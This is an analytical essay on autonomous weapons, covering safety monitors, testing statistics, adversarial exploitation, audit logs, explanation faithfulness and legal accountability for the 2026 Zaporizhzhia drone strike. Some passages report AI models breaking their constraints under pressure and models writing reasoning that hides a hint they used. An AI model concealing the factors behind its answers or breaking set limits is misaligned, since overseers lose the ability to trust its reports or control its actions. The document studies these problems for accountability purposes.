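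The blocking program is only as good as the rules and information it receives. It can check position and time with simple sensors, but it would have to recognise civilians to block attacks on them. For that it could use the AI's own classification, which may itself be wrong, or a simpler detector, which would probably be less accurate. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck and works out conditions under which a monitor can use the AI's output without losing its safety guarantee.

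A weapon also has no completely safe state to fall back on. A delivery drone can land if something seems wrong. If the patrol drone does not fire, the fishermen are safer, but an explosive boat may reach a ship with 200 people on board.

### What testing can prove

Where engineers cannot prove that a system is correct, they have to test it. Suppose the patrol drone encounters *n* fishing boats in trials and attacks none of them. If *p* is the chance that it wrongly attacks a boat in any one encounter, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

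$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the rate of wrongful attacks is below one in 10,000, the navy needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the drone meets 100 fishing boats a night, that takes 300 nights. A single wrongful attack during the trials would raise the requirement to about 47,000 encounters. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, the drone would attack a fishing boat about once every 100 nights.

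The calculation assumes that every trial is independent and takes place under the conditions of real use. Thirty thousand passes over the same 20 boats in a calm bay would not meet those assumptions. Simulations are much quicker, but they cannot reveal a weakness that depends on something they leave out. If engineers change the classifier, they have to start the trials again.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented practices for testing military and other AI systems. They found that these practices rest on eight assumptions, including that trials are independent and that the process producing the results is stable. They argue that all eight are less reliable for agentic AI, which pursues goals over many steps using tools and memory. An agent that remembers past missions may behave differently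 from the one the testers examined, even if nobody changed its software. They also cite studies in which many leading AI models broke their constraints under pressure. A drone with a fixed classifier and no memory between patrols avoids much of this unpredictability, which is a good reason to build it that way.

Richard and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave, but that narrower claims are possible if testing methods mature. For example, a navy might show that a system stays within specified limits on a specified mission. They suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) likewise calls for checks throughout a system's life.

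Rules on what counts as passing a test are still uneven. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and offer options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing". *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the department's core rules for buying software are less specific than its supplementary guidance about how AI should perform under varying conditions.

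### An enemy who adapts

Even a well-designed test measures only an average. If condition *c* occurs with frequency *w* and the drone fails at rate *p* under that condition, the overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

Testers can estimate how often fog will occur because the weather does not depend on a drone's weaknesses. But an enemy can look for the condition in which the drone fails most often and make it common.

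Suppose the drone wrongly attacks one in a million ordinary fishing boats, but half of the boats that carry a certain kind of metal reflector. No boat in the trials carries one, so the drone will very likely complete 30,000 encounters without a wrongful attack. An enemy who discovered the weakness could get these reflectors to local fishermen, and the drone would then wrongly attack half of their boats. The navy's calculation, though correct for the trials, would be no use for predicting that failure rate.

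The enemy could also disguise explosive boats as fishing boats. If the navy then lowered its confidence threshold to catch them, the drone would attack more real fishing boats. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* warns that an adversary can use decoys, false sensor signals or corrupted training data to search for conditions that testing did not cover. Testers can play the enemy and fix the weaknesses they find, but finding no more does not prove that none remain.

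### Changing the place instead of the machine

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also suggest improving control by keeping the machine out of situations it cannot handle. Their example is separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot safely mix with cyclists. The port authorities could likewise close the strip of sea to fishing between 11 pm and 1 am, mark it with buoys and broadcast warnings.

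If closing the strip cut the number of fishing boats the drone encountered from 100 a night to one, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean a wrongful attack about once every 27 years. Making the classifier 100 times more accurate would reduce the risk as much, but confirming the improvement would take three million encounters without a wrongful attack, or 82 years of patrols with the strip open. The closure relies on people obeying it rather than on the drone recognising them.

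A boat that still enters the closed water, which it may do because its engine has failed or its crew didn't hear the warning, is in as much danger per encounter as before. The closure also costs fishermen part of their income, although they can object to it before anyone is hurt. Civilians are much harder to clear from a town where an army is fighting, because some are too old or ill to leave and others have nowhere to go.

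## Can records and explanations show who should answer?

Suppose the drone patrolling the port sinks a fishing boat at 12:40 am and kills the two people aboard. Investigators have to find out what the drone detected, how its software classified the boat, what people had instructed it to do and what those people knew. Good records can show most of this, but not who should have acted differently, because that depends on each person's duties.

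### What an investigator has to reconstruct

The inquiry needs evidence about the people as well as the machine.

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Radar, camera and sound recordings | What could the drone have detected? |
| Software version and settings | Which classifier was running, and at what confidence threshold? |
| Classifier's output, second by second | When did the drone start treating the boat as a target? |
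| Orders and planning documents | Who chose the area, the hours and the permitted targets? |
| Test reports and earlier warnings | Had anyone noticed the weakness before? |
| Operator's screen and inputs | What could the operator see, and how long did they have? |

The operator's screen matters because a crew may misread or never see information that the system holds. Before the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's recorded data showed that it was climbing. Investigators with only the crew's testimony would probably have got this wrong.

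AI agents that plan over many steps need a fuller record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning and rejected plans as well as its inputs and actions. Investigators could then see, for example, whether the agent had dropped a plan to ask the operator.

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the processor's working memory disappear first, because the next computation may overwrite them. The model and its training data last longest and often reveal most about the cause of a failure, but usually the developer keeps them and the people harmed by the failure can't access them.

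### Logs and version records

A log is good evidence only if nobody could have secretly rewritten it after the accident. Engineers can make changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. They compute the fingerprint *h* of each entry *m* from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, m_i)$$

Anyone who alters the entry for 12:40 therefore changes every later fingerprint. If the navy sends each fingerprint to an outside auditor within seconds, it cannot later rebuild the chain without the auditor noticing.

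*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies this idea to groups of AI systems, robots and human supervisors. Each participant signs its messages with a secret digital key and lists the earlier messages it acted on, so a deleted message leaves a visible gap. The design assumes that nobody has stolen a key and that all influence passes through the recorded channel. Armed forces would often break the second assumption, for example when a commander tells an operator in an unrecorded conversation to stop querying so many targets.

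A tamper-evident log also preserves false information. If an enemy spoofs the drone's position, the log will contain the wrong position, correctly signed.

Investigators also need to know which software was running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a system's behaviour and the model, settings and context that produced it. Without this link, a supplier could update the model after an accident, and investigators might unknowingly test a version that would not have made the mistake.

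If a drone's classifier is fixed, engineers can log the software's fingerprint at launch and keep a copy ashore. This is harder for systems that learn in service. *Compliance by Design II*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, points out that legal reviews of weapons have generally dealt with software that did not change once the weapon was in use.

### Replaying the event

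With the sensor recordings and the right software, engineers can replay the decision and change one thing at a time. Suppose the drone gave the boat a score of 96% and needed 95% to attack. If the engineers leave out the radar data and the score falls to 60%, the radar echo was probably decisive. They can also show that a threshold of 97% would have spared the boat.

An exact replay is difficult because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a server handling several jobs at once may change the order. Du and Chen therefore run one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, investigators may instead have to repeat the replay many times. If the system attacks in 30 of 100 runs, they know it could make this mistake, but not exactly what caused it that night.

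Replay also becomes less reliable the further it moves from what happened. Investigators can test another threshold on the same radar data, but testing whether the drone would have recognised the boat from another angle requires images it never took, which a simulation would have to generate. Simulating whether the fishermen would have obeyed a warning that nobody broadcast would be even harder.

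### Do explanations reflect what the model computed?

For an image classifier, an explanation is often a heat map of the parts of the picture that most affected the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of making these maps. They replaced a model's learned parameters with random numbers, which should have changed the maps completely. Some methods still produced nearly the same map, so their maps could not have shown what the model had learned.

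Language models can write out their reasoning, but the written version may leave out factors that affected the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that changes its answer to match the hint also mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. The rate may be different for newer models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint while demonstrably using it. Models can also correct a mistake internally but leave the wrong step in the written reasoning, according to *Opening the Black Box* (2026).

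Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, although models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete because of a limited computing budget rather than unfaithful. This distinction does little to help an investigator if the omitted factor is the one that led to the strike. *Lie to Me* (2026) also notes that models can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because they omit key factors.

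Investigators can treat a model's written explanation as a lead and test it by rerunning the model. If the model's stated reason for recommending an attack was that the boat was heading for the port, they can change the heading in the recorded data and see whether the recommendation changes.

Explanations do not reliably help people catch a machine's errors beforehand, either. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. A heat map showing that the "engine" was a stack of crates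 might help the drone's operator in the same way, but only if the operator had time to look.

### When the evidence is missing

An attack drone usually destroys much of the evidence when it explodes. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 left more evidence than most. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the drones in that attack had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone's small computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view its terrain images and examine its code, which they said showed what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. Other drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

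The wreckage provided a lot of information, nearly all of it about the drone. It does not identify the person who sent the drone to a petrol station or show what that person knew about who would be there. Encryption might also have made the code unreadable.

An army investigating its own drone starts from a better position because it can keep the orders, permitted targets, software version and test reports at base, where the drone's explosion won't destroy them. The drone's final images and scores may still be lost, especially if it had no radio link. Investigators could then use the records at base to judge whether launching the drone was reasonable, even if they never found out why it hit the wrong target.

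Secrecy is a different kind of obstacle. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an AI financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. Its supplier, which has the model and training data, traces the fault with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The firm that uses the assistant has only logs and settings, and reaches its finding with medium confidence. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but not why, and the supplier has since updated the model.

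A military inquiry could have the same trouble with a supplier's trade secrets, and security classification would make it worse. The navy could require access to the model in its purchase contract and let security-cleared investigators run the replay. The public and most members of parliament would still have to take the investigators' word for the result.

### Archives proposed for the armed forces

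In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) of the US National Defense University propose a command model called SYNTHComm, short for "synthesized command". It would give AI more freedom in tasks such as sorting intelligence, but require immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets. A continuous archive would record how the system functioned, its sequence of decisions and what the operators entered. Lawyers could use the archive to check compliance, and commanders could use it to revise their tactics.

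The model's best feature is that it treats designers, commanders and field supervisors as parts of one chain of accountability, so an inquiry that followed the whole chain would have to look at decisions made long before the attack. But the model is an untested proposal, and Annett and Giordano do not specify how the archive would resist tampering. They also want supervisors to stay in real-time contact with the system, which would be impossible if a drone's link were jammed.

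The United States has come closest to a detailed legal requirement for records. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already calls for auditable data sources and methods, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to rewrite it (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Days later, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic used to select targets. A related Senate bill, published on govinfo, would also require records of operators' actions, with enough detail for a review after each engagement. The House's earlier draft left more to the Pentagon. The annual defence bill was not yet law on 8 December, the date on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires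 high-risk systems to keep logs but exempts those used only for military purposes.

The Senate committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its records could change who is to blame for a later accident. If the navy had recorded the patrol drone almost firing on three boats carrying metal crates, nobody could plausibly call an attack on a fourth unforeseeable.

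### A perfect log and four reasonable people

Suppose instead that there had been no near misses, and that every record of the attack on the fishing boat had survived. The boat was carrying wet metal crates, and patchy fog hid its crew from the camera. The classifier identified it as an explosive boat, with a score of 99.9%.

The designer had required the radar, camera and sound sensors to agree, and had no reason to suspect that all three could misidentify crates in fog. The tester had observed 30,000 encounters without a wrongful attack and accurately reported that the failure rate was probably below one in 10,000. The commander had read the report, checked the forecast and kept to the approved area. The operator could have stopped the attack but was answering a query from another drone, as the procedures required.

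Replay and the other records show that a different choice by any of the four would have saved the crew. Du and Chen grade each person's involvement in a harm with the formula

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

*X* is a minimal set of actions that would have prevented the harm if they had been different, and *W* is the set of any other actions that must be held fixed for this to be true. Here changing any one of the four people's actions is enough, so each person scores 1, the maximum. The scores measure involvement, not shares of blame, so they need not add up to 1. If two drones had each fired a missile that would have sunk the boat by itself, each drone would score one half.

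The calculation therefore identifies four full causes but not who is at fault. Du and Chen judge separately whether anyone breached a duty. When they changed only the standard of duty in their test cases, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of them. The tester would be at fault if the navy's rules had required tests with metal cargo, and the operator would be at fault if the rules had required putting any imminent attack before other queries. The log would be the same in both cases, so people have to choose the standard and defend it.

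They also prove that no amount of record-keeping can remove this difficulty. If someone can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake, no standard based only on recorded conduct can both clear everyone who complied and catch everyone whose wrong output caused the harm.

A fifth person should have to explain why they approved a drone that might wrongly attack a fishing boat as often as once every 100 nights, and why they left the water open to fishing. That decision may have been reasonable too, given the threat to the port. But it was a deliberate choice about other people's lives, and a log that starts at launch would leave it out.

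### Blame on the nearest human

The operator is the easiest person to blame because operators' actions are the easiest to log. A system can record every button press to the millisecond, but the decision to give one operator several drones may appear only as a line in a budget.

Du and Chen's tests of AI judges show that evidence about an accident can be badly misread. The judges named a culprit in every simulated accident where nobody was at fault, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". In other cases, a machine struck a worker because somebody had failed to order a halt before maintenance. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of these runs unless the researchers listed the person who had failed to order the halt as a candidate. Human investigators may do better than these language models, but they can also overlook a failure to act.

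In a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Kate Devitt uses the term "cooked apples" for people who take the blame, or blame themselves, for harm that the system around them gave them little chance to prevent. Her main example is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's software kept reclassifying Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the safety driver took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

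The driver had been looking at her phone and could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, although those two figures alone would suggest that she could have done nothing. She was partly to blame, but Uber had recently stopped putting a second person in each car, which made lapses of the kind Mackworth had found in the 1940s more likely. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal safety investigators, who had much of the same evidence, criticised the company's safety culture as well as the driver.

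Military software could produce the same narrow view of blame. Devitt notes that Palantir promoted its AI platform for defence in 2023 by promising a "secure digital record of operations". She argues that the marketing puts responsibility back on users without explaining how they can verify the model's output. A record that an analyst approved a target at 2:14 pm would be misleading if it omitted that the analyst had 72 seconds to decide and no independent source.

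ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that opacity and brittleness are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It wants suppliers to document known failures before the military awards a contract. Under *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for autonomous cyber defence, investigators would identify which safeguard failed and then ask whether the organisation using the system, its vendor or the infrastructure provider could have prevented or detected the failure.

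Laws that insist on human responsibility can help or harm operators, depending on how they define it. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Mark Kelly, links responsibility to people's ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, but adds "when appropriate given system design". If a system's design leaves an operator no real chance to intervene, the operator should not be held responsible for what the system does.

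Investigators can test how much chance the operator had to stop the attack by showing other trained operators the recorded screen, with the same workload and the same time to respond, without telling them how the event ended. If 45 out of 50 also fail to stop the attack, investigators should turn to the people who designed the screen and set the workload.

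## Who is legally responsible when an autonomous system does harm?

A court cannot punish a drone or make it pay damages, so a person, company or state has to answer for the harm it does. Some philosophers argue that there may be a "responsibility gap", where a machine does serious harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

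1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it well enough.
2. What a learning machine does depends on its training and experience as well as its instructions, so its makers and users cannot always predict or control it.
3. The machine cannot be responsible itself, because punishing it would mean nothing.
4. When such a machine does harm that nobody could have predicted or controlled, nobody is responsible.
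5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

Matthias thinks societies must either accept the responsibility gap or give up the machines that create it. Sparrow goes further and claims that using autonomous weapons is wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who act for themselves but whom it would be unfair to blame.

The claim about prediction is the easiest to attack. An owner who lets a vicious dog loose near a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even without knowing which child it would bite. Sparrow anticipates this objection. He accepts that an officer can take responsibility for a weapon that sometimes goes astray, as artillery does, but thinks this becomes less fair the more the weapon makes its own choices. His answer is reasonable for a machine whose choices surprise everyone, but much less convincing for a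 drone that has a short list of targets and is known to miss often.

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that a person who contributes to an attack is criminally responsible only if they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. A careless officer may therefore deserve blame without having committed a crime.

### What happened in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) ("Russia hits petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, dead and wounded") reported two dead and nine wounded that day. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

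The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone towards that particular petrol station, and that the drone's AI, trained to recognise propane tanks, selected the final target. The drone never reached the target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

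Meduza adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The radio silence and the missing antennas show only that nobody was steering it by radio, since it could have been flying to stored coordinates. The targeting code on its computer is better evidence that it chose its own target. Ukrainian officials and experts supplied all these findings. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three.

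Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The drone hit a building, as a cruise missile might, and does not seem to have mistaken anyone for a propane tank. The AI's choice of target therefore probably did not cause the deaths, but the lack of a human may have mattered, because a pilot with a video feed might have flown around the building.

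### An enforcement gap, or enough law already?

The international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law of war treats each attack as the result of a distinct human decision, and that criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He asks who intended the deaths when a drone's operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Once the drone loses its link to the operators, they can be held responsible only for what they did before the launch, and they may never have seen what it hit. He calls the result an enforcement gap.

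Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that the existing restrictions on weapons and attacks were strong enough for autonomous weapons. He held that the people who program and deploy such a weapon remain responsible for how they do so, and that a commander's decision does not relieve the others involved of their own duties. At the time, no army had fielded a fully autonomous weapon of the kind his critics feared.

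The two positions are partly compatible. Schmitt mainly describes who has duties, while Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that any court will enforce them. Whether the law itself also has a gap depends on what it requires of each person involved.

### The operator

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires both intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read that phrase to require virtual certainty, so awareness of a risk is not enough.

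No prosecutor could prove from the published evidence that the operators in Zaporizhzhia were virtually certain those three people would die, but a prosecutor would not need to, because intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object is also a war crime. The operator must have meant to target the petrol station and known the facts that made it civilian. The crime does not require that anyone die or that the weapon hit. It makes no difference that software chose which of the station's tanks to strike, because a person had already chosen the station as the target.

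The operators' best defence would be that the station was a military target. The law allows attacks on an object if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A station that fuels army vehicles could meet this test, but the published findings do not establish whether this one fuelled any.

If it did, the prosecutor would need another crime: launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The crash helps the defence here because, as Schmitt explains, the test is what the attackers expected. If they reasonably expected five civilian deaths and caused fifteen, the attack was lawful as long as five would not have been excessive. An operator who expected the drone to clear the building would not have included the people sheltering beside it in the expected harm.

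An officer's order to launch is no defence for the operator if the order was manifestly unlawful, as an order to attack a petrol station with no military use might well be.

### The commander

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is liable for the order, with the same requirements of intent and knowledge. Commanders may know more than operators, however, because they see more launches. Suppose each flight has a 2% chance of killing a bystander. An operator who launches one drone has good reason to expect that nobody will die. For an officer who plans 100 flights, the chance of at least one flight killing someone is

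$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87$$

With 300 flights, the chance that at least one will kill is 99.8%. It is unclear whether a court would accept this near-certainty as knowledge, because the crime concerns a particular attack and the officer does not know which flight will kill. But an officer who had these figures could not plausibly claim that the deaths were unforeseeable.

Command responsibility is a separate route to liability, with a lower standard. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) suggests applying this doctrine to commanders who deploy weapons with serious, foreseeable defects. Earlier, however,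 the paper says the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it presupposes control over human subordinates.

The earlier passage describes current law correctly. As Alessandra Spadaro explains in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), command responsibility depends on a relationship between people, which differs from control over a weapon. A Russian commander could therefore be liable for failing to stop a crew that knowingly attacked a civilian petrol station. But if the crew honestly believed that the station was supplying the army, they may have committed no crime, in which case the commander would not be liable under Article 28.

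The commander's knowledge of earlier strikes would matter a great deal. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and the case against the commander would be stronger if earlier ones had also hit buildings. On 9 July a drone struck a petrol station in the city again, killing one person and wounding three, according to UNN's *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) ("Russian army attacks petrol station in Zaporizhzhia"). UNN does not describe that drone as autonomous, but anyone who ordered the second attack after learning of the first knew that people gather at petrol stations.

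### Designers and reviewers

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, writes in *War Torts* (2016) that prosecutors could charge anyone who intentionally programs an autonomous weapon to commit a serious violation. They could also charge someone who recklessly deploys a weapon in a city when it cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Whether recklessness is enough depends on the court. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court applies a stricter standard in its reading of Article 30 of the Rome Statute.

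Training a drone to attack propane tanks is not obviously criminal, because armies also store fuel in tanks. The engineers may not have known that crews would send it to a petrol station among apartment buildings. If they did know, they could be accomplices, although the ICC requires that someone who aids a crime do so for the purpose of facilitating it. Marta Bo (2025), a researcher in international criminal law, adds that it is unsettled when a programmer counts as having committed or contributed to a war crime.

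She also expects causation to depend on what designers and users could foresee, and notes that opaque AI may make this test impossible to apply. It would be easier to apply in Zaporizhzhia, where investigators only have to establish why the drone flew too low and whether anyone knew that it might. They do not have to explain why a neural network selected one tank over another.

Russia should have reviewed the drone's legality before it entered service. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I, which binds Russia, requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers would have had to consider that a fuel tank at an army depot and one at a civilian petrol station can look identical on camera. They might have approved the drone for use against depots far from homes and forbidden its use in cities. States do not have to publish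 their reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russia carried one out.

The duty to review a weapon falls on the state, but Bo cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who argues that individual reviewers could in principle be criminally responsible for a serious failure to assess it.

### The company

The ICC can try only individuals, so it could try a company's staff but not the company. National courts can hear claims against companies, but anyone bringing a claim over Zaporizhzhia would first have to identify the right company.

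Nvidia made the small computer that apparently ran the targeting software. It costs a few hundred dollars and is meant for civilian robots. The company denied selling the computers in Russia and said it could not track every device that resellers pass on. Very little here connects Nvidia with a decision to attack a petrol station. The firm or army unit that trained the software would be a better defendant, but the published findings do not name it.

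Companies that knowingly build weapons also have strong protection from lawsuits. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' relatives sued the US government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis combat system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, holding that a statute that shields the government from claims over its forces' combat activities also barred the claims against the manufacturers. A defence company can therefore sell a badly designed targeting system without much fear of being sued by civilians the system harms. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules that make the companies liable.

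### The state

Under rules set out by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its international obligations. It answers for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. The Lieber Institute argues that attribution is difficult when a weapon acts unpredictably without specific human direction, but this seems too pessimistic, because soldiers launch the weapon. For Zaporizhzhia, showing that Russian forces launched the drone would be enough to attribute its use to Russia, without finding out who gave the order.

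Proving that the use of an autonomous weapon breached the law of war can be difficult. An essay on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, stresses that whether the use is lawful depends on what is known at the time of deployment. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise argues that critics of autonomous weapons misread the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, which forbids directing attacks at civilians and attacking indiscriminately. An army that takes every reasonable precaution and still kills a family by mistake may not have breached the law of war, in which case that law does not require the state to compensate the survivors.

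If the petrol station was civilian, Russia's attack on it broke the rules of war. Even if it was military, Russia had to take feasible precautions, and it seems not to have done so, because it flew a drone past an apartment building when nobody could call the drone off. The invasion was also unlawful, so Russia is liable for the damage it causes whether or not a particular strike broke those rules.

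The families would struggle to find a court that could make Russia pay. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the European Court of Human Rights cannot hear a case about a strike in 2026. In most countries, state immunity would block a claim. Ukraine's Supreme Court has refused Russia immunity since 2022, but a Ukrainian judgment is hard to enforce abroad.

### Would a human have been more accountable?

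In a 2023 article, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that a responsibility gap should worry people only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. A soldier who fires at a car, honestly believing it is a tank, has not committed a war crime. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, its operator is not criminally responsible either.

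In October 2015, a crewed American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

Heller expects machines eventually to misidentify fewer targets than humans do in many situations, and so to leave fewer wrongful killings for which nobody is guilty. Suppose human pilots wrongly kill civilians in 20 of every 1,000 attacks, and investigators find a guilty person in five of those cases. Suppose also that autonomous drones wrongly kill civilians in ten of every 1,000 attacks, and nobody is guilty in any of them. The number of cases with no culprit falls from 15 to ten, so by Heller's measure the accountability gap shrinks. Ten fewer attacks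 kill civilians, which matters more than any trial. But a bereaved family's chance of seeing someone convicted falls from one in four to zero, and commanders have less reason to fear being caught.

Bo objects that armies publish too little about human error for anyone to make the comparison, and that human and machine errors are hard to separate when each leads to the other. She also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. Calling every wrongful strike a mistake can hide failures that someone should have corrected. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses Heller's argument to excuse inaction, but it does not show that keeping a person in control would make a conviction more likely.

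Heller's standard is also harder on Russia than it may first appear. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) puts the burden on the state to show that its weapon can follow the law at least as well as soldiers could in the same situation. Heller thinks weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. Russia has not shown that an experimental drone can meet it when flying between apartment buildings.

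### Responsibility over the system's life

Bo instead looks for responsibility wherever people had control, from those who labelled the training images to those who chose the route. She expects criminal law to shift from punishing people who intend harm towards punishing those who knew of a risk or failed to supervise. Otherwise, she fears, courts will blame the nearest operator, as accident inquiries have blamed pilots for the failures of automated aircraft.

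A broader inquiry would catch decisions that a narrow one misses, but knowledge spread among several people may not make any of them guilty. Suppose an engineer knows that the drone sometimes fails to clear tall buildings, and a mission planner knows that the route passes apartment blocks. If they never speak, neither knows that the mission is likely to kill someone. A criminal court cannot combine what they knew to convict one of them.

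A state can make one officer responsible for comparing an autonomous drone's known faults with its route before each mission. If regulations require this check, an officer who fails to make it breaches a duty, and a military court can punish the breach even if nobody intended any harm. Without such a rule, responsibility for decisions made over the drone's life cycle is easier to assign to the state than to an individual, because the state's duty to take precautions covers both the engineer and the mission planner.

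### Liability without a trial

Someone could well be criminally liable for the Zaporizhzhia strike, most plausibly whoever chose the petrol station, but a trial is much less likely. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems. In this case, prosecutors would have to identify the person, prove what that person knew about the station and get them into custody.

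Autonomy makes it harder to prove what a weapon's operators knew. In 2025, UN investigators concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson were crimes against humanity, based partly on videos that the drones filmed and Russian channels posted online. The videos showed what the pilots could see. A drone that flies without a link to its operators sends them no such video, so they can say they saw nobody.

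The other obstacles would be the same if a pilot had flown the drone. The ICC has jurisdiction over war crimes committed in Ukraine, and in 2024 it issued warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over attacks on the power grid, so it does pursue people who plan campaigns from a distance. But Russia is not a member and does not hand over its citizens, and the court does not hold trials without the accused. Ukrainian courts can try people in absentia, though a conviction leaves the person free in Russia.

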